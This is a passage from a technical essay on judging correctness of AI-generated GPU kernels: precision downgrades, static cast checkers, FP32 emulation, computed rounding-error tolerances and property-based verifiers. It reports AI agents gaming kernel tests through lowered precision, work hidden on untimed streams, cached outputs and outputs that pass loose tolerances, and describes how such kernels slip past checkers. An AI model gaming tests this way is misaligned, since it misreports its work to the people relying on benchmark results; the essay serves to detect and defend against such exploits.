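| Work hidden on untimed GPU streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reused cached output | 67 | 1.6% |
| All flagged submissions, including rarer exploits | 589 | 14.5% |

The percentages imply roughly 4,050 submissions, all from AI agents that NVIDIA ran to produce fast baselines. Precision downgrades make up 44% of the flagged kernels, and they may be more common on FP32 tasks than across all tasks. If all 259 downgrades were on FP32 problems, and the agents submitted equally often to every problem, about 19% of the FP32 submissions were downgrades.

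It is less clear how many of the 259 kernels should count as violations. NVIDIA's team recognizes that some problems don't need 32 bits, so it permits lower precision inside a kernel if the input and output types match the task and the results meet tight tolerances. The counts don't separate kernels that missed the tolerances from kernels that the language model flagged. On the tolerance view, the first group simply failed the test and the second is acceptable. On the strict view, all 259 are violations, and so are any downgraded kernels that NVIDIA let through.

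*CuTeGen* (2026), which describes an AI system for writing kernels, addresses the disagreement by reporting in its results table the share of tasks on which the best kernel lowered the precision. An older system, CudaForge, lowered it in 24% of the cases for which it reported a speedup, often by using FP16 or BF16 while keeping the running sums in FP32. Readers can then decide whether to discount the speedups, based on the view they hold.

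### Searching the source code for casts

Enforcing a rule about the arithmetic inside a kernel requires inspecting the kernel's code. KernelBench has an optional static checker, which inspects code without running it. A check for precision downgrades was among the last additions before simonguozirui merged the checker. The checker searches the source code using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. For example, a pattern could detect conversions to FP16 by matching PyTorch's `.half()` or CUDA's `__float2half`.

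The checker returns a verdict with a list of errors and a list of warnings, and users choose which groups of patterns belong in each list. In the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's reinforcement-learning setup, an error sets the reward to zero, while a warning appears in the training log. A pattern that wrongly flags legitimate code as an error can therefore harm training. The lab's sample log messages include "Contains 'pass' statement (inheritance bypass)", with a reward of zero. In Python, `pass` is a statement that does nothing. A submission can use it to cheat by inheriting the reference's code and adding nothing, but `pass` also occurs in legitimate programs.

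Text patterns that detect casts have similar problems. They can match a comment, a branch that never runs, or a harmless conversion, such as rounding an FP32 running sum to FP16 at the end of an FP16 task.

They also miss a lot:

- **Other spellings.** The NVIDIA forum thread *Does static_cast can support half data type?* gives two ways to write the same conversion, `__float2half(a)` and `static_cast<half>(a)`. The person answering expects both to compile to roughly the same machine code, but a pattern for one won't find the other.
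- **Settings.** All of GPT-5.6 Sol's precision losses on KernelQuest came from switching on TF32, which requires no cast.
- **Compiled code.** Lin and colleagues found submissions with machine code hidden in long text strings, which neither a pattern nor a human reader could easily inspect.
- **Hardware.** Tensor cores can return numbers in FP32 format that have fewer accurate digits than FP32. PyTorch's *Some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought* describes how the last bits can be zeros because the hardware never computed them. Nothing in the source code reveals this.

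PaliC, who reviewed the checker, suggested parsing the code into a syntax tree, which would at least separate instructions from comments. simonguozirui kept the text patterns for the first version, partly because they can quickly scan large numbers of existing kernels. KernelBench's *Evaluation* guide still describes the checkers as experimental and lists syntax trees, review by language models and more run-time checks as planned.

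A language model can identify the purpose of a type conversion, which a text pattern can't. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review 453 kernels that had passed the tests on hidden inputs and beaten the TF32 version of PyTorch. They told the models to consider, among other things, whether type conversions preserve the required precision. The audit ended with six confirmed hacks, or 1.3% of the kernels. But people disagree about what precision is required, and if the instructions don't define it, a model may apply its own interpretation.

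### Recovering FP32 accuracy from FP16 parts

The hardest case for a ban on casts is a kernel that converts to FP16 without losing much accuracy. Ootomo and Yokota (2022), in *Recovering single precision accuracy from Tensor Cores*, split each FP32 number x into two FP16 numbers:

high = x rounded to FP16

low = (x − high) × 2,048, rounded to FP16

The original number is then approximately high + low/2,048. Multiplying the remainder by 2,048 (2¹¹) keeps it from becoming too small for FP16's range.

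For example, FP32 stores 0.6 as 0.600000024. The high part is the nearest FP16 number, 0.600097656. The remainder is −0.0000976324, and multiplying it by 2,048 gives −0.199951172, which FP16 can store exactly. Dividing that by 2,048 and adding it to the high part recovers the original FP32 value exactly. Some numbers lose precision, but Ootomo and Yokota calculate that, for random digits, the two parts preserve an average of 22.75 of FP32's 23 stored significand bits.

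To multiply two numbers a and b, the kernel uses their parts:

a × b ≈ high_a × high_b + (low_a × high_b + high_a × low_b) / 2,048

This leaves out the product of the two low parts, which is too small to matter much. For 0.6 × 0.6, the high parts alone give 0.360117. The formula gives 0.36000002, and the exact product of the two stored numbers is 0.36000003. The relative error falls from about 3 × 10⁻⁴ to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, below FP32's unit roundoff. A matrix product needs three FP16 products instead of one, but tensor cores are fast enough to make this worthwhile.

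An earlier method, by Markidis and colleagues, also used two FP16 parts but didn't match FP32's accuracy. Ootomo and Yokota traced the errors to the tensor cores, which round toward zero when they add to the running sum. In their simulations, rounding toward zero reproduced the errors, while rounding to nearest gave FP32's accuracy. The missing digits weren't the cause, because ordinary FP32 arithmetic was more accurate even after they cut the last bit off every input. They therefore moved the main running sum from the tensor cores to ordinary FP32 arithmetic. On an A100, their kernel matched the accuracy of NVIDIA's FP32 routine at 51 trillion operations per second, compared with a theoretical peak of 19.5 trillion for the GPU's ordinary FP32 cores.

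In a test of Ootomo and Yokota's method with inputs between about 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻¹⁰, the FP16 parts all became zero. A version that uses TF32 parts covers nearly the whole FP32 range but is slower, at 33 trillion operations per second. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), which models tensor cores in formal logic, also gives inputs for which Ootomo and Yokota's method has a larger error than the earlier method.

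A newer version avoids the range problem by using BF16, which has the same exponent range as FP32. At NVIDIA, Bayraktar, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM*, split each FP32 number into three BF16 parts. Each part holds eight significant bits, so together they hold all 24 bits of the FP32 significand. The method computes all nine products of the parts. On NVIDIA's GB200, BF16 tensor cores have 28 times the peak speed of ordinary FP32 arithmetic, which leaves a possible speedup of about 3 after the extra work, and the team measured speedups of up to 3.

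Bayraktar and colleagues also compared the emulation's accuracy with that of native FP32, using double precision as the reference. Over 10,000 pairs of 160 × 160 matrices at each level of difficulty, the emulation had a lower average error and was usually more accurate than FP32 in over 60% of cases. In a weather-forecasting test with 1,000 forward and backward transformations, its errors were about the same as FP32's or smaller. They acknowledge that no emulation can be more accurate every time, since native FP32 sometimes rounds to the exact answer. Their version can also return "not a number" where FP32 would return infinity.

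### Whether a ban on casts should catch emulation

A literal ban on casts would treat two versions of the convolution kernel from the Stanford search alike, even though one is less precise. The kernel used a high/low split to keep extra digits until round 11, when the model dropped the split. A cast detector would flag the kernel both before and after that change.

The same detector would not flag code that uses NVIDIA's emulation. According to a talk by Bayraktar (2025), users can turn it on by setting the environment variable `CUBLAS_EMULATE_SINGLE_PRECISION` to 1. Ordinary FP32 calls to cuBLAS, including those from other libraries, can then run on BF16 tensor cores. A ban enforced by checking submitted code for casts would therefore reject an agent's own emulation routine but allow a call to NVIDIA's.

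The main argument for the strict view was that FP32 gives a guarantee for all inputs, not just the tested ones. That argument counts against plain FP16, and against the FP16 split if a task permits very small or very large inputs. It hardly counts against the three-part BF16 method, which covers FP32's range and is more accurate on average. If the aim is to protect the user, the rule should require FP32's accuracy and range and let the optimizer choose the hardware instructions.

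Turing nevertheless rejects emulation. This is defensible for a benchmark, because engineers set the speed targets without emulation and everyone competes under the same rule. But the rejection doesn't mean the emulated attention kernel was inaccurate, and Turing reports no error for it. The advantage of Turing's rule is that a reviewer can enforce it by reading the code, whereas a rule about accuracy requires someone to work out how large FP32's own errors would be on the task.

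### The Linpack rule

Supercomputing has a similar disagreement and keeps two benchmarks because of it. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires a standard elimination method with about ⅔n³ double-precision operations for n equations. It explicitly excludes solving the system in lower precision and then refining the answer. It also excludes software that emulates floating-point arithmetic with integers, so an accurate result isn't enough to qualify an entry.

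The second benchmark, HPL-MxP (formerly HPL-AI), is for machines with fast low-precision hardware. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) notes that 64-bit performance fell between NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Under HPL-AI's *Rules*, a program first factorizes the matrix in mixed precision, which takes most of the time, and then corrects the solution in 64-bit arithmetic until it has 64-bit accuracy. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) distinguishes mixed-precision algorithms, which use different formats for different steps, from emulation, which reproduces a single high-precision operation with low-precision hardware.

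The organizers of the HPL-MxP benchmark made 16-bit floating point the lowest precision allowed after entries that used FP8 began to appear around November 2025 and distorted the rankings. Lockwood, in *HPL-MxP*, explains that moving the factorization from FP16 to FP8 roughly doubles a machine's score, even though the machine solves the same problem to the same accuracy. The organizers wanted the ranking to measure more than the speed of a machine's narrowest arithmetic, which an accuracy check could not ensure.

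## The view that the tolerance should be computed from rounding error

Supporters of computed tolerances think test authors should calculate how large a correct kernel's error could be for each output and use that as the tolerance.

A correct kernel's error depends on the operation, the number formats, the number of terms in each sum and the input values. A single pair of atol and rtol values has to be wide enough for the case with the largest error, which makes it too loose for the rest. Sarkar's *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that hand-picked tolerances are typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as the errors measured on the kernels.

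Shi found that the tolerance needed varies widely even within one operation. RMSNorm, a step in many language models, divides each row of numbers by its root mean square, after adding a small constant ε to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. In BF16, correct implementations of its gradient needed atol and rtol of 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs, but 0.125 on rows whose mean square was close to ε, because dividing by such a small number magnifies rounding errors. A tolerance loose enough to never reject correct code on those rows is therefore 20 times too loose for ordinary ones.

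The basic idea has precedents in industry. *DirectML Operator Tolerance Conformance*, a slide deck on Microsoft's machine-learning library, recommends choosing the kind of tolerance to suit the operator. It lists the number of input elements that go into each output element as one of the factors that contribute to error.

### The worst case for a sum

The calculation starts with the inner product, because matrix products and convolutions are made up of inner products. In the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u.

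Suppose a kernel computes s = x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ from left to right. The first product picks up one rounding error from the multiplication and another from each of the n − 1 additions, so it ends up multiplied by n factors of the form 1 + δ. Later products join the sum later and pick up fewer. No other order of addition gives any product more than n factors. Together, n such factors differ from 1 by at most

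γₙ = nu / (1 − nu), provided that nu < 1

so the computed sum ŝ satisfies

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

This bound holds for every input and every order of addition, barring overflow and underflow. That suits a test that has to accept any order, but the bound is usually far too large. In *Numerical Stability of Algorithms*, the numerical analyst Nicholas Higham points out that nu reaches 1 at n = 2,048 in FP16 and at n = 256 in BF16, so the bound guarantees nothing for longer sums, yet deep learning uses half precision successfully. In *V-ABFT* (2026), a paper on detecting hardware faults in matrix products, Gao, Hua and Chen put worst-case thresholds at 10,000 to 100,000 times the actual errors.

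Part of the explanation is that real kernels rarely add from left to right. Higham's blog post *Can we solve linear algebra problems at extreme scale and low precisions* (2021) explains that splitting a sum into blocks shrinks the error bound. If a kernel splits 4,096 products into 64 blocks of 64, sums each block and then adds the totals, each product goes through at most 127 roundings. But a test can use the smaller bound only if it requires kernels to add in blocks.

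### Why errors usually grow with the square root of n

The worst case also requires every rounding error to be as large as possible and to push the sum in the same direction. In practice the errors partly cancel, as in the estimate for the Stanford convolution, and their total grows roughly with √n. Numerical analysts had long used this as a rule of thumb before Higham and Mary (2019) turned it into a theorem in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*.

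They assume that the rounding errors are independent and average zero. Taking the logarithm of the n factors turns their product into a sum, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its average. The result replaces γₙ with

γ̃ₙ(λ) = exp(λ√n u + nu² / (1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√n u

where λ sets the level of confidence. For an inner product, the new bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2n × exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). With n = 4,096 and λ = 6, this is more than 99.98%.

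The table compares the two bounds for a sum of 4,096 products. The FP16 column is for a kernel that rounds every product and partial sum to FP16, but most FP16 kernels keep the running sum in FP32.

| Quantity, for n = 4,096 | FP32 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| nu | 2⁻¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |
| Worst-case factor γₙ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | undefined |
| √n u | 2⁻¹⁸ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 |
| Probabilistic factor γ̃ₙ(6) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.21 |

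In FP32, the probabilistic bound is about a tenth of the worst-case one. In FP16, the worst-case analysis gives no bound, and the probabilistic bound is 21% of the summed magnitudes, which is still large.

Even λ = 6 was larger than necessary in practice. When Higham and Mary computed 5,000 FP32 inner products with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the bound with λ = 1 failed only once. It also held for all but two of the 1,139 matrices from real applications that they factorized in double precision.

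They found two cases in which the assumptions fail. If all the products are equal, the same rounding error repeats, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. If all the products are positive and the sum is very long, the running total grows so large that adding another product no longer changes it, and every error then has the same sign. In FP32 this started at around a million terms, but in half precision it starts at around 10,000. The second case matters for kernel tests because some KernelBench tasks draw their inputs uniformly between 0 and 1.

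### Cancellation makes relative error unbounded

Both bounds multiply a small factor by the sum of the products' magnitudes, not by the magnitude of the result. Dividing by the result gives the relative error:

|ŝ − s| / |s| ≤ γ × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|) / |x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ|

where γ stands for either factor. If all the products are positive, the fraction on the right is 1. If large positive and negative products nearly cancel, it can be arbitrarily large.

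For example, if the x and y values come from the standard normal distribution, the magnitudes of 4,096 products add up to about 2,600, while the magnitude of the result is typically about 64. The probabilistic FP32 bound is then 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ × 2,600, or about 0.06, which is 0.1% of a typical result. But about one result in 1,300 is smaller than 0.06 in magnitude, and for those results the permitted error is larger than the result.

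No value of rtol can cover such elements, so atol has to. But the right atol depends on the size of the products. If the inputs are ten times larger, the products and their rounding errors are a hundred times larger, and an atol that was about right becomes far too strict.

### Precision plans

A bound for one sum isn't enough to test a whole kernel, which may chain together sums, divisions, exponentials and conversions between formats. Shi's tool numoracle, from October 2026, extends the calculation to complete kernels. The tester supplies a reference program, which defines the intended mathematics as if numbers had unlimited precision, and a precision plan. The plan specifies:

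- the format of every stored intermediate result and output
- the accumulation format of every sum
- every conversion to a scaled 8-bit or 4-bit format
- the accuracy of functions such as the exponential

The plan for one version of RMSNorm's forward calculation in BF16 goes roughly like this:

1. Square the BF16 inputs and add up the squares in FP32.
2. Divide the total by the row length, add ε and take the reciprocal square root, all in FP32.
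3. Multiply each input by that number in FP32 and round the results to BF16.
4. Multiply by the weights in FP32 and round the output to BF16.

A kernel may add the squares in any order, divide the work into blocks of any size, and use the GPU's fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds only once. It must not round anywhere else. If it splits a sum between processor cores and stores the partial sums in BF16, for instance, the plan has to include those extra roundings.

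This precisely defines a precision downgrade as a rounding that the plan doesn't contain, whereas a reordering error comes from a choice that the plan leaves open. The definition is stricter than the check, because numoracle examines only the outputs. Ootomo and Yokota's method of recovering FP32 accuracy from FP16 parts adds roundings that an ordinary FP32 plan doesn't contain, so it counts as a downgrade under the definition, but it passes the check if its outputs are accurate enough.

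The plan also doesn't settle whether an FP32 task permits TF32 products. Whoever writes it can include rounding to TF32 or leave it out, depending on their view, but the decision is written down before the optimizer starts work. The same goes for smaller matters, such as whether a kernel may use the PyTorch setting that lets some GPUs truncate intermediate sums in half-precision products.

### From the plan to an allowance

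The tool runs the reference in double precision on the same inputs as the kernel. Alongside each value v, it tracks how far a correct kernel's value could be from v. Each rounding in the plan adds an error of up to about u × |v|. The tool combines errors from separate roundings by adding their squares and taking the square root, so errors of 3 and 4 give 5 rather than 7.

Errors that come from the same rounding can't be treated as independent. Shi gives the example of rounding 1 + 3 × 2⁻⁹ to BF16, multiplying it by each of 4,096 ones and adding up the results. The rounding changes the number by 2⁻⁹, and this error is added 4,096 times, so the sum is off by exactly 8. A tolerance that assumed the errors were independent would allow an error of only 1.42 and reject every correct kernel. Numoracle allows 17.1 because it records that the errors come from the same rounding.

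For each output element, the final allowance is

B = D + min(W, λR), where λ = √(2 ln(8N/δ))

D covers errors that the tool can't treat as random, such as errors from approximate library functions. R is the size of the random errors, combined by squares where they are independent, and W is their worst-case total. N is the number of output elements, and δ is the allowed probability of a false alarm, which Shi sets to one in a million for the whole kernel call. For a million outputs, λ is about 7.7.

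The bound check requires every output to be within B of the reference value. A second check, the rounding-interval check, tests the last step, when the kernel rounds its result to the output format. Suppose the exact value before this step is 1.905, and a correct kernel could be off by 0.0005 by then. The nearest BF16 numbers are 1.8984 and 1.9063. Everything between 1.9045 and 1.9055 rounds to 1.9063, so that is the only acceptable output. A kernel that truncates instead of rounding would return 1.8984. This error of 0.0066 is within the bound check's allowance of about 0.0079, but the rounding-interval check rejects the output.

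### How many faults the tool caught

Shi tested numoracle on 13 operators written in Triton, taken from three libraries for language models: Liger-Kernel, Unsloth and vLLM. The tests covered BF16, FP16 and FP32, with four array shapes each, on an A100 and on a newer GPU, the RTX PRO 6000. On each GPU, Shi ran the original kernels 3,960 times and ran variants that should behave the same, such as ones with different block sizes or orders of addition, 30,000 times. None of these runs caused a false alarm.

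To measure false acceptances, Shi planted faults in the kernels, one at a time, and excluded any that caused a crash or never changed the output, which left 124. A check caught a fault if it rejected the faulty kernel and accepted the correct one on the same input. The table gives the results for the RTX PRO 6000. The middle columns cover only the original kernels, and "difficult rows" have a mean square or variance close to ε.

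| Check | Correct runs rejected | Correct runs rejected, difficult rows | Faults caught, of 124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 0% | 0% | 116 |
| AMD's proposed formula | 18% | 0% | 83 |
| Each library's own tolerances | 8% | 15% | 77 |
| atol = rtol = 10⁻² | 6% | 24% | 76 |
| PyTorch's defaults | 34% | 47% | 59 |

By Shi's categories, 63 of the faults lower precision. They skip a conversion to FP32, add a rounding, keep a running sum in a coarser format, or apply a constant in low precision. At most three of the eight faults that numoracle missed were of this kind, so it caught at least 60 of the 63.

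That is less reassuring for FP32 tasks than it looks. Numoracle flagged 85% of the BF16 runs of faulty Liger kernels but only 43% of the FP32 runs. Shi attributes the difference to generous allowances for library functions in FP32. But Numoracle missed roughly 2,900 FP32 runs, and only about 750 of the runs it missed across all three formats had a changed output. So in most of the missed FP32 runs, the fault can't have changed the output. Many of the planted faults round a value to the format of the inputs, which has no effect when the inputs are already FP32. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the downgrade that earns the most reward on KernelBench, from FP32 to a 16-bit format.

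The tool also did well on real mistakes. In one, a Liger kernel kept a matrix product in the 16-bit format of its inputs, which the developers later corrected. Numoracle detected the mistake on 128 of 200 inputs on the RTX PRO 6000 and on 86 of 200 on the A100, where its allowances are wider. The library's own earlier test, which Shi replayed on 120 inputs, never detected the mistake and rejected the corrected kernel 40 times.

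### Fixed tolerances with better tuning

The comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to fixed tolerances, because numoracle uses a double-precision reference, while the fixed tolerances are applied with a low-precision one, whose own errors cause some of the false alarms.

Shi therefore gave fixed tolerances several advantages. In one version, Shi set a separate tolerance for each operator and format, with full knowledge of the planted faults and of every correct run. When outputs were compared with a double-precision reference, these tolerances caught 51 of the 53 Liger faults, one more than numoracle, and raised no false alarms. But on the difficult rows, which were not used to set the tolerances, they rejected 52% of correct runs.

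Developers don't usually know the faults in advance, so Shi also tried 400 configurations tuned only on correct runs with normally distributed inputs at one shape. They differed in the reference, the safety margin and whether each output had its own tolerance. Among those with at most 1% false alarms on every group of Liger inputs, the best caught 31 of the 53 faults. Allowing 10% false alarms raised this to 42. Any configuration that caught 50, as numoracle did, rejected at least 12% of correct runs on the main inputs and at least 35% on the difficult rows.

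The advantage was smaller in the other libraries. At the same 1% limit, the best tuned tolerances caught 22 of Unsloth's 27 faults and numoracle caught 25. Of vLLM's 44 faults, the tolerances caught 36 and numoracle caught 41. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Tuned tolerances did worst when the inputs changed. Shi applied one tuned tolerance per library, and these tolerances rejected 29% of correct runs on inputs spread over six orders of magnitude and 30% on rows with a large common offset. This is good evidence that the tolerance should depend on the input. It also limits how much we can trust tolerances fitted to earlier correct runs.

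### AMD's cheaper formula

Developers at AMD have proposed a formula that needs no shadow calculation. Shi quotes it from a request for comments on aiter, AMD's library of AI kernels, where some tests for mixture-of-experts networks had a fixed atol of 100. The proposal is

rtol = f × max(u_c, u_o, K × u_acc)

atol = f × M × max(u_c, 2u_o, K × u_acc)

Here u_c, u_o and u_acc are the unit roundoffs of the formats for computation, output and accumulation, and K is the number of terms in each sum. M is the largest reference output, rounded down to a power of two, and f is a safety factor.

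AMD already ships something very similar in its Composable Kernel library. One function in *check_err.hpp Source File* returns the largest of the computation roundoff, the output roundoff and K times the accumulation roundoff. Another multiplies the same quantities by the largest possible value to get an absolute threshold.

For an FP32 matrix product with K = 4,096, a million outputs and normally distributed inputs, M is 256 and K × u_acc is 2⁻¹². With f = 1, AMD's formula allows an error of about 0.08 on an output of 64, nearly the same as numoracle's formula for ordinary FP32 sums. This agreement is partly luck, because with inputs uniform between 0 and 1, AMD's formula allows about 0.5 for a typical output and numoracle's allows only about 0.03.

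The formula needs only the formats, the length of the sums and the largest output, so adding it to an existing test takes a few lines of code. But it doesn't account for the products that make up each output. If large products cancel in every sum, M is small while the legitimate errors are large, so the formula can reject correct kernels. In Shi's tests, it rejected 54 of 80 correct FP32 runs of SwiGLU, which contains no long sums. A larger f would prevent some of these false alarms but would also miss more faults.

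### Long FP32 sums get too much room

A computed tolerance isn't always tighter than a hand-picked one. The sample KernelBench task from earlier multiplies FP32 matrices to produce 65,536 outputs, each a sum of 131,072 products, with a typical size of 362. The magnitudes of the products in each sum add up to about 83,000, √n u is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, and λ is about 7.3. Numoracle's formula therefore gives an allowance of about 13.

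| Rule | Allowance for an output of 362 | Allowance for an output near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, original | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| KernelBench, 2026 | 0.036 | 0.0001 |
| numoracle's formula | 13 | 13 |
| AMD's formula, f = 1 | 11 | 8 |

A kernel that rounds its inputs to FP16 and keeps its running sums in FP32 has a typical error of about 0.1 on this task. With BF16 inputs, the typical error is about 0.9, and the largest error in any output is about 4. Both downgrades pass under either computed tolerance but fail KernelBench's original check, because many outputs are so close to zero that an error of 0.1 exceeds what the check allows.

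The fixed thresholds aren't right either. A plain left-to-right FP32 sum is a correct kernel, but its typical error here is about 0.002, so it would probably fail the 2026 check on some of the outputs near zero.

The computed allowance is so wide because the √n bound has to cover inputs whose products all have the same sign. When the signs are random, the partial sums stay small and so do their rounding errors. Higham and Mary, in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, prove much smaller bounds for data that average zero. For such data, the error relative to the summed magnitudes of the products is of order u, regardless of the sum's length. On the sample task, u times those magnitudes is only 0.005, so a tolerance based on this analysis could accept correct FP32 kernels and still reject the FP16 version. A benchmark that draws its inputs from a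 normal distribution could use this tolerance, since those inputs average zero.

Shi's 13 operators don't include a plain FP32 matrix product, so the experiments don't show this problem. Most of the allowance in those tests came from the rounding error of the final conversion to the output format, which is large in BF16 and FP16 and tiny in FP32.

### Assumptions about rounding and hardware

The one-in-a-million limit on false alarms depends on Numoracle's assumption that each rounding error averages zero given the errors before it. This is weaker than Higham and Mary's assumption, which also requires the errors to be independent. Connolly, Higham and Mary prove in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that the weaker assumption holds if the hardware rounds up or down at random with suitable probabilities. Ordinary rounding to the nearest number is deterministic,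 so the same kernel makes the same errors each time it runs on the same input. Shi therefore treats the one-in-a-million limit as a property of the model of rounding error, not as a frequency that could be observed by repeating a test.

The tool has a mode that drops the zero-mean assumption and uses worst-case totals throughout. In the tests on Liger and Unsloth, the share of faulty runs it detected fell by only about four percentage points in this mode. The difference is larger for more complicated calculations, with allowances becoming 2.2 to 2.8 times wider for matrix products in 8-bit and 4-bit formats and 4.4 times wider for cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in language-model training.

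Tensor cores break the assumption outright when they round toward zero, because the errors then don't cancel. For a sum of K products, numoracle adds a worst-case allowance of

(K + 2K/b) × 2u × (|x₁y₁| + … + |x_K y_K|)

where b is the number of products that the hardware adds at once, and u is FP32's unit roundoff. Shi estimated b by running test sums on each GPU, and got 16 for the RTX PRO 6000 and 8 for the A100. For a BF16 version of KernelBench's sample task on the newer GPU, the formula gives an allowance of about 1,500, four times the size of a typical output. The check would accept almost anything.

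The hardware estimates also depend on the quality of the samples used to make them. Calibrating the tool for a new GPU or compiler takes less than a minute and covers about four million inputs for each mathematical function. An earlier formula for the tensor cores worked until Shi tried sums with one very large product and many tiny ones, where the error exceeded the formula's allowance by up to 97%.

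### Inputs without a verdict, and the work of writing plans

When numoracle can't rule out that a correct kernel would overflow, it returns "inconclusive". This happened in 634 of 17,016 runs with unusual inputs on each GPU, all of them with FP16 activation functions whose outputs were close to the largest FP16 number. This is a minor problem for a speed reward, because a trainer can discard uncertifiable inputs beforehand. Whether an input can be certified depends on the reference and the plan, not on the submitted kernel.

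Speed is also unlikely to be an obstacle. For the Liger kernels, checking the outputs took a median of 83 times as long as running the kernel, but that was only 5 to 14 milliseconds on the RTX PRO 6000.

Writing the plans takes more effort. Most of the Liger references took 10 to 29 lines of code each, including the plan, but a more complicated operation from vLLM took 145 lines with its helper functions. Mistakes in a plan cause wrong verdicts. During development, one of Shi's plans treated a BF16 product as FP32, and numoracle rejected correct kernels until an audit found the error.

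Shi could base each plan on an existing kernel. For a benchmark of AI-written kernels, someone would have to write the plan from the task alone, before seeing how a kernel might combine or reorganize the steps. For example, Liger's RMSNorm can apply its weights in either BF16 or FP32, and both are reasonable. A plan that permits only the more accurate option may reject legitimate designs, while one that permits both lets the optimizer introduce more numerical error.

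### Faults that one run can't reveal

If a faulty kernel returns an output that a correct kernel could also have returned, no check that accepts all correct outputs can catch the fault on that input, however tight its bounds. Shi states this as a formal proposition, though it follows almost directly from the definitions.

One of the planted faults adds ε in the wrong place in a normalization kernel. On ordinary rows, this changes the output by about one part in a million, well below BF16's rounding error. On rows whose mean square is close to ε, it changes the output by orders of magnitude, and numoracle caught it every time. Checking finer outputs can also help. Two faults in a cross-entropy kernel went undetected when the test checked only the average loss, but numoracle found both from the losses of individual rows.

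Combining many runs can help expose a fault, because the fault repeats while random errors average out, but correct kernels have systematic errors too. In Shi's runs, correct normalization kernels made errors with a consistent bias in magnitude 56–64% of the time, where symmetric errors would give 50%. A combined test would have to allow for such biases, and nobody has yet worked out how large they can legitimately be.

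## The view that closeness tests need exact properties or proofs beside them

Some faults have nothing to do with how far an output is from the reference, so no choice of tolerance can catch them. For example, a kernel may write its result to the same block of memory every time. Each result is correct when the test reads it, but the second call overwrites the first result, even if the caller has kept it for later use. Another kernel may return slightly different numbers each time it runs on the same input, all of them within the tolerance.

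The closeness formula also gives wrong results for infinity and for NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0). Every comparison with NaN is false, so the formula rejects a kernel that correctly returns NaN. If the reference value is infinite, the allowance is infinite too, and any finite output passes. Libraries therefore need special rules for these values, and PyTorch's closeness function has an option that treats two NaNs as equal. With that option on, the usual test would catch a kernel that replaces NaN with an ordinary number, but only if the inputs led to a NaN, and KernelBench's random inputs are not extreme enough to do so.

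People who hold this view would keep the closeness test and add checks of exact properties, proofs, or both.

### Properties that every correct output has

KernelBench's softmax task shows how much a simple property can add to a closeness test. Each row contains 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1. Their exponentials lie between 1 and e, and softmax divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which is at least 393,216. No output can therefore exceed about 7 × 10⁻⁶, far below the tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) point out in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that a kernel filling the output with zeros passes. They also passed the test with a kernel that skips half the outputs and with another that stores every value one place too far to the right.

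But the outputs in each row must add up to one. The row of zeros adds up to 0, too large an error to come from rounding, and the half-finished row adds up to about 0.5 if the skipped positions contain zeros. The shifted row still adds up to almost exactly one, so catching it requires another property, such as the rule that the largest input must produce the largest output.

Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, warns that many such properties hold exactly only for real numbers. Adding the same constant to every input of a softmax should change nothing, but in floating-point arithmetic it can change the last digits, so the check needs a small tolerance of its own. Veit also measured Freivalds' algorithm, a fast property check for matrix products. If C = AB, then Cx must equal A(Bx) for every vector x, and computing both sides takes far less work than computing AB again. With ten random vectors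 on an H100, the check took 0.48% of the time needed to compute a 32,768 × 32,768 product. It can detect skipped computation without a trusted reference, but it is much less useful for detecting a small loss of precision because both sides contain rounding errors.

Whole-number inputs give a stricter test of precision. Suppose one matrix contains whole numbers up to 4,095, the other contains only 0, 1 and −1, and each sum has at most 4,096 terms. Every partial sum is then a whole number smaller than 2²⁴, which FP32 stores exactly. A kernel that adds the products in FP32 makes no rounding errors in any order of addition, so it must match the reference to the last bit. TF32, FP16 and BF16 can't store 2,049, so a kernel that converts its inputs to any of them will almost certainly get some totals wrong. Ootomo and Yokota's high/low split passes because it stores 2,049 as 2,048 plus 1. The test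 works only for operations made of products and sums, and an optimizer that trains against it could learn to recognize whole-number inputs.

### A verifier with twelve gates

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) turned this approach into a program with twelve checks, which they call gates. They based the gates on Veit's list of twelve kinds of "contract" that a kernel can break.

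Three of the numerical gates need no threshold:

- **NaN and infinity.** The verifier puts NaNs and infinities at known positions in the input. The output must have NaNs and infinities in the same places as the reference, with the same signs.
- **Repeatability.** Five runs on the same input must give identical bytes. The verifier also looks for kernels that reuse the memory of earlier outputs.
- **Subnormal numbers.** These are numbers closer to zero than the smallest normal value. Some kernels replace them with zero for speed, and the gate requires the kernel to treat them as the reference does.

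The other tests compare sizes, so they need thresholds. They run the kernel on extreme inputs (such as values around a million or a millionth), on other array shapes, and in FP16 and BF16 as well as FP32. For reordered sums, the threshold grows with √N, as in the computed tolerances of the previous section.

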